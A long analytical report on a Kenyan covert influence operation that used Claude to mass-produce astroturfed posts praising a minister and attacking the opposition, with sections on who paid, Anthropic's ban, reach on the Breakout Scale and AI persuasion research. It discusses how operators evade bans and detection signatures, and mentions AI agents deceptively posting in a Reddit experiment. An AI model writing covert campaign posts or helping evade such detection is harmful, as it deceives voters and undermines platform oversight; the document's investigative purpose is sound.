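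John's team started by six in the morning and posted every few minutes, producing up to 3,000 posts before noon. Each member ran a dozen or more accounts and kept spares in case X suspended some. An account needed at least 10,000 followers to be useful, which could take a year, so established accounts are more valuable than the text posted from them.

### What the work pays

The interviews give similar rates of pay over several years.

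| Source | Period | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation | 2021 | $10–15 a day for three campaigns, or about $250 a month on a retainer |
| Global Voices | 2022 election | About Sh1,000 ($7) per campaign, compared with Sh700 at other times |
| Amnesty International | 2025 | Sh25,000–50,000 ($190–390) a day for a whole network |

Amnesty International's full report makes clear that the last amount was the total cost for John's 20 colleagues. Its press release, *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025), could give the impression that each of them earned that much. An equal split would give each person Sh1,250–2,500 a day, close to the other rates. Several influencers in the Global Voices article were university students, and one called the work a side hustle.

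Covert campaigns are cheap for clients too. In 2021 an agency selling Twitter's official advertising in Kenya offered a promoted trend for $3,500 a day, according to the BBC. A day of John's network cost about 5 to 11 per cent of that, and its posts were not labelled as advertising.

Writing is a small part of the expense. Claude could write John's 3,000 posts in 60 batches of 50 for about $3, at the Sonnet 5.5 estimate of 5.2 cents a batch. Claude could also supply the unique posts that Nyakundi said a campaign needs.

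### Shops and politics on the same accounts

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found a pro-government network on X partly by spotting repeated text. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections*, published in December 2024, examined more than a dozen hashtags that the network promoted between 19 June and 10 July that year, during the protests against the finance bill. Seven accounts once posted the same thread within three minutes.

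DFRLab tracked the hashtags with the monitoring tool Meltwater Explore and found that most were active for only two days and peaked on the first. On 28 June, #RutoOurPresident received more than 2,500 engagements from over 450 accounts in about four and a half hours. More than 40 accounts in the network had been set up that June or July, although DFRLab could not confirm that they were created for the campaign.

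Some of the accounts had also promoted a supermarket chain, a flour brand and an outdoor equipment shop. At least 29 accounts seemed to work for or use Twiva, a Kenyan company that connects influencers with businesses. Elsewhere in the article, DFRLab linked more than 50 accounts to a marketing firm. Twiva did not respond to DFRLab's questions.

This overlap doesn't show that Twiva arranged the political posts. An influencer can get work promoting a flour brand through one company and accept a political job from someone else. DFRLab also noted that many accounts pushing the political hashtags did not take part in the other campaigns. No known evidence connects Twiva to the operator of the Claude account.

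The study does show that mixing retail and political promotion was not new in Kenya. The network's accounts also accused Kenyatta and Gachagua of exploiting the protests, even though Gachagua was still Ruto's deputy. GTG-54004 attacked the same two men about two years later. That could mean the same people were behind both campaigns, but Gachagua had since become one of Ruto's main rivals, so any pro-government campaign would have had reason to attack him.

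The evidence on who paid for earlier campaigns is weaker than the evidence on how they worked. John's description of his methods is believable partly because it matches other findings. Twenty people with a dozen accounts each would control 240, and the data journalist Linda Ngari found about 200 accounts that posted over 3,000 tweets for an anti-protest campaign on the morning of 8 July 2024. John said he had not joined that campaign.

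But Amnesty published no payment record to support what he said about his government contact. Amnesty also interviewed activists who blamed "527 bloggers", their name for propagandists they believe the government pays. Kipchumba Murkomen, the interior minister, replied that the government did not sanction harassment or violence against any citizen, according to Amnesty. He did not say in that reply whether anyone in government had paid for pro-government hashtags.

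In 2021 Twitter confirmed at least one coordinated network and acted against about 100 accounts, but said it could not independently confirm that anyone had paid for the tweets.

The trade has served opposing interests. In 2021, influencers defended one of Kenyatta's projects and accused its critics of taking money from Ruto. In 2024, others attacked Kenyatta and defended Ruto. A marketer's posts are therefore poor evidence of the marketer's own politics.

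### An earlier influence business that used Claude

Anthropic had already found a commercial operation of this kind among its customers. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described an influence-as-a-service business, a private operation that sells covert political promotion. The business ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. According to Anthropic's longer report on the case, the accounts promoted Kenyan political figures and development projects, among other things.

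That business gave Claude a bigger role than the Kenyan operator did. It had Claude create a political persona for each account and decide whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, although nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm that a state was involved.

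There is no known link between that business and GTG-54004. Anthropic did not mention one in its account of the Kenyan case, and an interest in Kenyan politics is too common to suggest one. The earlier case does show that a seller of political promotion may work for several clients with different aims, which is relevant to how many people might have been behind the Kenyan posts.

### How much Anthropic could tell about the client

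Anthropic had not identified the exact organisation responsible for the campaign. It considered the campaign plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement.

Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, which makes such involvement somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a client's name need never appear in a request to Claude. A client could send talking points by phone or WhatsApp, and the operator could enter them without saying where they came from. Anthropic made its firmest attributions in cases where users revealed more. The people working for Iranian propaganda institutions repeatedly named their employers and roles, and their documents had official footers. In the United Arab Emirates case, a file named the senior officials who were meant to receive the work. Anthropic reported no such material from Kenya.

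Finding the middleman doesn't necessarily reveal the client. Anthropic traced the fake news sites to LKM Company but could not confirm who had commissioned the articles. It knew less about the Kenyan operation, for which it had a persona but no company name.

The evidence for political alignment was the posts' pro-administration tone and hashtags, which show whom the posts favoured. Anthropic also noted that the praise and the attacks on the opposition followed the same template, which it considered consistent with "a single, coordinated electoral communications effort". But the operator used that template for shops too, so sharing it doesn't mean that the posts had the same client. The template shows that one marketer produced all the posts, but one client could have ordered both political messages, or two clients could have ordered one each.

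It is unclear what Anthropic meant when it said it had removed "the account and the organization behind it", because it also said it had not identified the organisation responsible. It may have meant the operator's own business in the first statement and the client in the second. Or the first "organization" may be a technical term, since Anthropic's developer platform uses that word for a customer's shared workspace.

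### Who might have ordered the posts

Four explanations are compatible with what Anthropic published.

| Possible client | What fits | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| An official body, such as the energy ministry or the president's communications staff | The posts promoted a government decision, and influencers have described working for government figures | The same talking points in an official document that predates the posts |
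| A party or a politician's team | Both messages would be useful in the 2027 election | A payment or briefing from a campaign official |
| A private supporter | A small campaign costs little enough for one person to fund | A payment from someone acting without a politician's instructions |
| No client | Anthropic reported no instructions or payment from anyone else | A sales pitch that used the posts as samples, or signs that the operator simply held these views |

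There is some precedent for an official body being the client. One influencer told Global Voices that he had become a salaried employee at State House, the president's office, where his team promoted Ruto's projects with hashtags such as #DeliveringThePlan. The energy ministry would have had a reason to publicise the tariff decision but much less reason to attack Gachagua and Kenyatta, while the president's staff could have wanted to do both. Kenya Power is an unlikely client, because the posts praised Wandayi for stopping something the company had asked for.

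The second explanation, that a party or politician's team ordered the posts, most easily accounts for both messages. The focus on Wandayi is weak evidence that the client had a particular interest in him, since the ministry's website credited "the Government" and a general campaign for Ruto might have been expected to credit the president. But Anthropic described only a large portion of the posts, and the rest may have praised Ruto. Such a client could come from Ruto's party or from Wandayi's own, ODM, which works with the government and has its own reasons to promote him.

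The low prices make it harder to rule out a private supporter. At the rates John gave, one day of trending would cost about as much as a modest advertisement. A businessperson who wanted the minister's goodwill or a local politician hoping for a place on a party's ticket could afford that. Such a person might tell Wandayi afterwards or never.

The operator may also have had no client. A marketer who already controlled accounts could promote a well-known minister for free and show the results to politicians before the election. The Malaysian case is partly similar: the Turkish company behind it sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The operator may equally have been a government supporter using tools from work. In the Bangladeshi case, one man promoted a party, and Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded him.

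A paid commission is still the most likely explanation. The operator was probably a marketer, the Kenyan trade depends on commissions, and someone had decided on the messages before Claude wrote anything. This reasoning is based mostly on how other campaigns have worked. It suggests the client was close to the governing side, but cannot show whether the client was a party, an official or an admirer.

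The evidence cannot show that Wandayi was involved. Anthropic reported no contact between the operator and Wandayi or his staff. He gained from the posts, but politicians often gain from things they did not order, and others can easily act on their behalf because the marketing trade uses middlemen. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account but did not say that he had asked for them.

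### Records that could narrow the choice

Anthropic already has the times of the operator's sessions, which could help show who ordered the posts. If the operator asked for posts celebrating the end of the tariff application before Wandayi announced it on 3 June, someone with inside knowledge probably supplied the talking points. Requests made in the days after the announcement would fit all four explanations, because anyone could have read the news by then.

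X's records could show which accounts used the two hashtags first. If official or party accounts introduced them, the operator might simply have copied them. If they first appeared on anonymous accounts and officials adopted them within minutes, coordination would be more likely. The records could also show whether the accounts promoting Wandayi had also advertised the retail brands, and therefore whether the operator controlled those accounts or hired their owners.

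Payment records would be better evidence than either. Madung and Obilo's interviewees received their money through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile payment service, which records transfers. Payments from the operator to influencers would show only who had posted. To find the client, investigators would need to trace payments to the operator and separate them from what the shops had paid.

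## OpenAI's tip and the removal of the account

A tip from OpenAI helped Anthropic find the operator. The tip concerned what Anthropic called "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordinated inauthentic behaviour in Kenya, identified the operation and removed the account. It also built detections around the operation's "behavioral signature", meaning habits that could reveal the same person on a new account.

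Anthropic gave no dates for these steps. The tariff posts almost certainly date from between June and August 2026, so the removal probably does too. OpenAI may have sent its tip only days before the removal, or before the tariff posts existed.

### What OpenAI had seen

"Recidivist" normally describes someone who comes back after a company has removed them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) uses the word in that sense for a Russian operation that tried to use OpenAI's models again after the company exposed it in October 2024. If Anthropic meant the same thing, OpenAI had already banned someone connected with the Kenyan campaign and then caught them returning. It is unclear whether that person was the Claude operator or a colleague, and whether the work on ChatGPT was political, commercial or both.

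OpenAI has no known publication about this earlier activity. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) came out 16 days before Anthropic's report, but it covers only Russian accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel.

The closest match on Kenya is Operation "No Bell", an OpenAI case from February 2026. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reported that this network, which also came from Russia, commented on local politics in Kenya and South Africa. No known evidence connects it to the operator.

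OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) described a case closer to the Kenyan one, in which ChatGPT accounts wrote articles and short comments about Ghana's 2024 presidential election. The accounts supported Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia and criticised his opponent, John Mahama, and OpenAI linked them to a business with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. A similar report on the Kenyan activity could show when the operator started and whether the messages were political before the tariff dispute.

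The Kenyan case is the only one of Anthropic's nine influence cases that began with a tip from another AI company. The Central African case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and Anthropic found the other seven through its own investigations and detections. Most of the Kenyan operator's requests looked like ordinary marketing, so Anthropic's systems may not have flagged the account before the tip arrived.

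### What the behavioural signature could contain

Anthropic did not say which habits its new detections cover, so they can only be inferred from what it reported about the operator's work.

The batch size is the most obvious signal but nearly useless on its own, because many marketers order posts in round numbers and the operator could ask for 45 next time. The template is more promising. The operator reused it word for word for shops and politics, and someone starting again on a new account may well paste in text that worked before. A detection system could compare new requests with the old template and flag close matches, even after small edits.

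The instruction to hide the coordination is an even stronger sign, but people can word it in many ways, so a system would have to recognise its meaning, not just match a phrase.

Detection that requires all of these habits would protect honest customers, whose requests may show one of them but rarely all. However, an operator can escape it by changing just one.

Habits are useful for identifying users because other identifying details are easy to replace. People working for the Iranian propaganda institutions, for example, registered with foreign phone numbers and used VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic said it expected the people it had banned to open new accounts, so it had built ways to detect them. It presumably had the same aim in Kenya.

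Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that 11.4 million accounts were banned from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, for violations of all kinds. Investigators examined the Kenyan account individually, but they could not have done that for most of the accounts in that total, so much of the work of banning accounts has to be automatic.

### The rules the operator broke

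Anthropic removed the account before its current Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. The rules in force that summer banned artificial political movements that misrepresented their source or scale. Anthropic said in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it had already prohibited networks of fake accounts, but under rules scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new version puts those rules into one section on deceptive campaigns.

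Anthropic's current ban on astroturfing clearly covers requests for posts meant to pass as the views of many unconnected citizens. Anthropic also prohibits distributing content through seemingly independent accounts to hide its common source. That rule applies if the accounts Anthropic found promoting Wandayi were publishing the operator's posts, as the company evidently believed.

Whether the operation broke two other Anthropic rules depends on facts the company did not establish. One bans concealing who sponsored a political message, which applies only if the operator had a sponsor. The other bans selling deceptive campaigns as a service, which would require a customer or at least an attempt to find one.

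The section on deceptive campaigns also covers commercial deception, so the operator probably broke the rules by turning a shop's promotion into tweets that looked like ordinary people's remarks. Anthropic might therefore have had grounds to close the account even if the operator had never written about politics.

A separate rule against false or misleading political information is harder to apply here because the praise for Wandayi had a factual basis and the claim about the opposition was partly a prediction. The astroturfing rule doesn't have this problem, since even a true statement can break it.

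### "The organization behind it"

Anthropic said it had removed "the account and the organization behind it", which is puzzling because it named no organisation in the Kenyan case. It used almost the same words about the Central African operation, which it linked to the Russian influence organisation Politology. Anthropic has no power over Politology except to deny it access to Claude, so "removed" can hardly mean more than cutting off that access.

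"Organization" may be the technical term for a customer's shared workspace, which a single person can have. This would explain the puzzle, but Anthropic has not confirmed it, and its description of its general method is some evidence against it. There, Anthropic said it bans accounts and attributes activity to "the organization behind it", where the phrase plainly means a real body. The sentence about the Kenyan operation may just be a careless version of that one.

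On either reading, Anthropic only stopped the operator's access to Claude. The marketer known as "SHANKI" or "Elkins Marketer" could keep working for shops and politicians. Capital FM reported, in a story republished by allAfrica, that Anthropic had banned "the accounts involved", which readers could take to mean the accounts that published the posts. Anthropic reported removing only one account, which was a Claude account.

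### What a ban can achieve

The ban stopped the operator from producing more posts with that account, but it could not remove text the operator had already copied elsewhere. The operator could also easily have saved the template in a document or a WhatsApp message.

OpenAI's tip is evidence that one company's ban may not end a campaign like this. The operator had apparently lost access to ChatGPT at some point but was able to work with Claude. The operator may not have simply switched companies, though. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, notes that the same actor may use different models for different parts of the work. The Russian operation "Stop News", which OpenAI thought was consistent with the work of a marketing company, also used other companies' AI tools to make videos.

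The Kenyan operator could have worked similarly, using another model to write some of the drafts that Claude then polished, though Anthropic reported no evidence of this.

Downloadable models are harder for companies to police, because someone who runs one on their own computer has no account to close and no company can read their requests. Setting one up takes more effort than opening a chat app, but short political posts do not require the most capable model. A determined operator could therefore replace Claude in this campaign without much loss of quality.

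Companies can make it harder for influence operations to move between their services by sharing what they know. AI companies and social media companies also give each other tips. OpenAI investigated one Russian network aimed at Africa after a tip from Meta, the owner of Facebook, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication about African security. In the case of the supposed Israeli think tank, Meta acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

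Without OpenAI's tip, the Kenyan operator might have kept the Claude account for much longer. But a company can share a tip only after it has caught someone, and the recipient then has to find the matching account. Anthropic did not say what OpenAI's tip contained. An email address could have led Anthropic straight to the account, while a sample of posts would have required a wider search.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic passed on what it learned. In five of the other influence cases, Anthropic mentioned sharing technical details with outside partners or publishing them for their use, but it did not do so for Kenya. In the report's introduction, it says only that it shared intelligence "where appropriate".

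Identity checks could make it harder for a banned person to return. Dawan Africa (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had introduced them for some users. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number.

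A banned marketer who had to pass this check again would need another person's help. That help might be easy to find in a trade where people already rent out verified X accounts. Anthropic prohibits customers from giving a banned person access, but to enforce that rule it would have to notice that someone else was using the account.

Anthropic requires identity checks for only "a few use cases", and it did not say whether it had ever checked the Kenyan operator. It said it did not know exactly who was behind the campaign, so the operator had probably not verified the account under their own name.

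Even a successful identity check would not help another company recognize the operator. Anthropic says it shares verification data only with its fraud-prevention partners, unless the law requires more. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that a tip to OpenAI would not include a banned user's passport details.

The ban probably did little more than inconvenience the operator. When a company acts quickly on another's tip, each new account becomes less useful, but anyone willing to use a downloadable model can avoid both the tips and the identity checks.

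### The accounts on X

Only X could remove the accounts that published the posts on its platform, and it is unclear whether it did. Anthropic did not say whether it had given X any account names or whether X had acted. In the Bangladeshi case, by contrast, Anthropic said it had shared its findings with the platforms that carried the videos.

Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic's text on the Kenyan case names no posting accounts. For the French agency's network, Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites with their matching X accounts and said a full list was available separately. With a similar list of the Kenyan accounts, a Kenyan journalist could see which had disappeared and what the others were promoting now. Searching for the two hashtags is a starting point, but it could also turn up real supporters of the minister.

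Losing the X accounts would probably have hurt the operator more than losing Claude, because John estimated to Amnesty International that a useful account can take a year to build. Social media companies sometimes remove such networks. Vanguard reported that Meta took down 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages in the "No Bell" case. If X left up the accounts promoting Wandayi, whoever controlled them could keep posting text written by another AI model or a person.

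## How far the posts reached and what effect they could have had

Anthropic put the Kenyan operation in Category One, the lowest step of a six-step scale, and said it had failed "to reach or influence any real people". But a Category One operation can still have thousands of readers, so the rating, even if correct, would not prove that nobody saw the posts about Wandayi.

### The six categories

Ben Nimmo, who has studied influence operations since 2014, designed the Breakout Scale so that investigators could compare operations as they found them. He introduced it in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the American think tank Brookings, and restated it with more examples in an essay for Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). To apply the scale, an investigator counts the platforms that carry an operation's content and the communities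 that see it, then checks whether journalists, public figures or governments have repeated the content.

| Category | How far the content spreads | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet each other and nobody else retweets |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
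| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream media reported on it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that included two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
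| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had run |

Nimmo uses "community" to mean any number of like-minded people, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper, who get their news or other content from a common source. A fiercely partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers can stay in Category One because its followers already agree with it and it isn't gaining converts.

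The Breakout Scale measures potential impact. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presented this as an advantage, since investigators can use the scale without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025), which compares six ways of assessing such campaigns, notes that on social media the scale counts platforms but not views, shares or reactions. A Category One rating therefore does not show how many people saw a post.

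### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its report, and the Kenyan one came last.

| Operation | Category | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Four | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets carried the content |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Three | Several platforms, with channels aligned to Iran's Revolutionary Guards spreading the content |
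| Bangladesh | Three | Videos matching the output appeared on several channels and accounts across platforms |
| United Arab Emirates | Three | Activity on several social media platforms |
| LKM Company | Two | The network's own websites and X accounts, with no breakout |
| Malaysia | Two | Several platforms, with no evidence of breakout into authentic communities |
| MEK | Two | Several platforms, through the movement's own media and amplifier accounts |
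| Kenya | One | Fake accounts and "local influences" on a single platform |
| Russian state media | Not rated | None given |

Anthropic describes Category One as Nimmo does but uses Category Three more loosely. Nimmo reserves Category Three for content that reaches several communities on several platforms. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although it said it had found no evidence of a wider audience. It put the Malaysian operation, which had also used several platforms without breaking out, in Category Two. By Nimmo's definition, the Bangladeshi operation probably belongs in Category Two as well. To explain the Emirati operation's Category Three rating, Anthropic cited only platforms, which is not enough under Nimmo's definition either.

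Under stricter ratings, some of the other operations would be rated closer to the Kenyan one, but it would still rank lowest because it is the only rated operation that Anthropic found on just one platform.

The Category One rating for the Kenyan operation is right if the influencers all posted to the same circle of government supporters. The operation belongs in Category Two if its posts reached separate communities on the same platform, such as football fans who followed one influencer and small traders who followed another. Nimmo's example of this kind is a Russian operation that stayed on Instagram but reached both gun-rights supporters and Black Lives Matter supporters. Anthropic did not say who the Kenyan influencers were or who followed them.

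The press coverage of September 2026 does not raise the operation's category, although it brought the operation's claims to people who had never seen the posts. Brookings' summary of the 2020 paper requires only that mainstream media amplify an operation, but Nimmo's 2022 essay specifies uncritical reporting. The Capital FM story that allAfrica republished said in its first sentence that the messages came from a covert campaign. If a newspaper had quoted one of the posts in June as the view of an ordinary Kenyan, that would have been a Category Four moment, but no such article is known.

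Nimmo warns that investigators can push an operation into a higher category by exposing it carelessly. He suggests that it may be better to keep watching a Category One or Two operation until they are confident who is behind it. Anthropic went public without knowing who was behind this one, but it had already closed the account, and it summarised the posts in its text instead of quoting them, so the operator gained little publicity.

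### "No reach" and "no reach observed"

Anthropic published no view counts, follower counts or number of accounts for the Kenyan operation. Among the other operations, it reported more than 250 commenting accounts for LKM Company, about a thousand fake accounts for the Malaysian platform and about 300 for the Emirati network.

Anthropic described other operations more carefully. It said that most of LKM's articles drew "little observable engagement" and that it could not confirm how much authentic engagement the MEK's amplifier accounts had attracted. The sentence about Kenya has no such qualification, although Anthropic could not track the Kenyan posts any better after publication.

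The sentence also seems to contradict itself. If the "local influences" were influencers, they presumably had real followers. John, whom Amnesty International interviewed, said an account needed at least 10,000 followers to be useful. Many of those followers may be fake or inactive, but a post from such an account would very probably appear on at least a few strangers' screens.

Anthropic could reasonably conclude only that its investigators saw no sign of the posts spreading beyond the cluster. The usual signs are replies, likes and reposts from unconnected accounts, and people who only read a post leave none of these.

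X also wouldn't show what happened to a post that someone copied into a private chat. The data analyst João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos, in another essay in the collection by Smith and colleagues, explains that every forwarded WhatsApp message puts a separate copy on the recipient's phone, and that messages are hard to trace through private chats. If a Kenyan had pasted one of the operator's posts into a family group, it would have spread to a second platform without leaving a trace that Anthropic could find.

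Still, the audience was probably small. Across all nine cases, most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. In its introduction to the cases, Anthropic says only that the Kenyan operator "prepared" posts ahead of the election, so some may never have been published. Kenyan journalists would also have had a good chance of noticing a hashtag that trended for a day, and none is known to have written about these two hashtags before the report. This evidence doesn't prove that nobody saw the posts.

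### What data from X would settle the question

X displays a view count under posts, but the count does not show whether a view came from another account in the network or from someone outside it. X's internal records could show this.

X would first need to know which accounts belonged to the operation. Anthropic could help by giving X the text Claude produced, which X could compare with published posts, including any their authors had deleted. X could then count how many people outside the network were shown each post and see whether they came to it through an account they followed, a recommendation, a search or the trending list. It could also check whether #PowerReliefKE or #PoweringTheNewKenya ever trended in Kenya and how many unconnected accounts used them.

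Anthropic's statement would be almost literally true if nearly all the views came from inside the network, but wrong if the posts had reached 50,000 Kenyans outside it. Even then, the Category One rating could be correct if those people all belonged to a single community of government supporters.

Some uncertainty would remain about the hashtags. Bastos dos Santos points out that it is hard to prove whether a post became popular spontaneously, through the platform's algorithm or through coordination.

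Viewing data would also not show whether anyone changed their mind. EU DisinfoLab calls changes in attitudes or offline behaviour "effective impact", and says measuring them often requires research with human subjects. No researchers are known to have asked Kenyans about these posts, so the available evidence comes from experiments on other material.

### Whether AI-written text persuades its readers

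People who read a political argument written by an AI model tend to move towards it. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants in total. Those who read AI-written messages changed their attitudes significantly more than a control group, even on divisive American issues such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

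*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how far AI-written text can move opinion. The researchers tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale. Most of the people they tried to persuade talked with a chatbot, but some only read a 200-word message. The conversation moved opinion 2.94 points (41 per cent) further than the message when GPT-4o produced both, and 3.60 points (52 per cent) further when GPT-4.5 did. This implies that the message alone moved its readers by about seven points.

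The best evidence from a real propaganda campaign comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its staff mostly copied articles from other sites word for word. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories with a chosen slant. The change became visible when some articles appeared with the model's notes still in them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two periods using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

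After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period before it used AI. It also covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers measured this by topic entropy, which is higher when an article's content is spread over more topics. The average per article rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

A survey of 880 American adults tested whether quality had suffered, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Respondents read an article and said how far they agreed with its main point and how credible they found the website. Both sets of articles raised agreement well above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and respondents' ratings of the site's credibility were nearly the same for both sets.

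Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else at DC Weekly changed at the same time as the switch. Output had dropped in the two months before it, so they used the busier period for comparison. Their results still suggest that AI helped the propagandists produce more text without making each piece more convincing, which fits Anthropic's view of what Claude added in Kenya.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), an earlier experiment, found much the same for single articles. Among people who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda. GPT-3 is now very old, but a better model might not have helped the Kenyan operator much. According to a Bocconi University summary of research on single political messages, even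 small models can match human writers.

All of these researchers made sure that participants saw the text, but a covert campaign has to find its own readers. This is the main argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. A message's total effect depends on its effect per person and on how many people see it. A post that moves 200 readers by seven points each has a smaller total effect than one that moves 100,000 readers by a tenth of a point each.

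DC Weekly published thousands of articles, most of them to make the site look like a real newspaper. Its best-known success was a single false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including some members of the US Congress. The story is Category Five on Nimmo's scale because politicians passed it on.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in general. It predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that durably changing public opinion at scale will remain difficult. The Kenyan operator could produce 50 posts for a few cents but had too few readers.

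### Why chatbot results do not carry over to a feed

Many of the most striking recent results on AI persuasion come from conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. These results don't show that AI-written tweets are similarly persuasive.

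In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive conversations with a chatbot averaged nine minutes and seven turns. The chatbot could answer each objection as it came up, while a post's author has to come back to answer any. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paying attention to the subject, unlike someone scrolling through a mix of posts on X.

Length also matters, because the most effective instruction in those experiments was to supply facts and evidence, and a 280-character post has room for only one or two claims. Given that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Across the different strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later, but nothing comparable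 is known about short posts.

Researchers disagree about how much conversation itself adds to persuasion. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in the United States and found that neither interactive exchanges nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The Kenyan operator's apparent decision not to tailor posts to different groups therefore looks like less of a weakness, though a tweet still isn't equivalent to a full argument that a study participant has agreed to read.

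The closest match to reading a feed may be an experiment in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026). For each of three topics, participants gave their opinion, read three messages from their peers and gave their opinion again. The overall distribution of opinions changed little, and on average the messages moved people slightly towards more balanced positions. This suggests a much smaller effect than the chatbot studies do, although reading three messages from assorted peers is different from reading dozens of posts that all argue for the same side.

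Evidence from live platforms is scarce, partly because testing covert persuasion means deceiving people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines 1,532 comments that AI agents posted in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, during an experiment on users who had not consented. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The paper analyzes the identities and rhetorical tactics the agents used, so it does not show how many people changed their minds. Members of r/ChangeMyView also go there to have their opinions challenged, unlike most people who use X.

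Simulations avoid the ethical problem but cannot show whether posts persuade real people. *IO Factory* (2026) models whole influence campaigns on an artificial social platform, following each post from its author to the simulated users who see it, but states that its results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

If genuine influencers spread the Kenyan posts, a field experiment from the 2024 US election campaign is relevant. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers encouraged young adults to follow a handful of video creators. Incentives to follow progressive-minded creators increased people's political engagement and moved their policy attitudes to the left. A comparison group followed creators who almost never discussed politics, which helped separate the effect of political content from that of spending more time on social media.

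Creators can influence their followers, but those participants followed real personalities over a sustained period. A Kenyan influencer who pastes a few lines about electricity between advertisements draws on much less trust, though followers might still take the praise more seriously than they would from a stranger's account.

### Making a view look popular

The operator's method was also suited to changing people's impressions of public opinion, which most of these experiments do not measure. Someone who sees thirty different accounts thank Wandayi may not think any better of him, but may come to believe that many other Kenyans do.

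This matters most for the claim about the opposition. A voter who stays home because everyone seems to think the coalition is finished may still prefer Gachagua to Ruto, so a survey that measured only which politician voters liked best would find no effect.

The disguise could also help with ordinary persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive to those who had been led to see it as politically biased. The operator's invented citizens did not seem biased, as the energy ministry obviously would when posting about its own minister. The study tested a chatbot, not fake accounts, so it is only indirect evidence.

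Signs of popularity may influence people less than marketers assume. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 people each rated 21 political headlines with randomly assigned numbers of likes, shares and comments. Some also saw credibility assessments from ChatGPT, which shaped their perceptions more than the engagement numbers did. But likes under a headline are a weaker signal than many apparent citizens making the same point in their own words, and the participants were judging news, not estimating public opinion.

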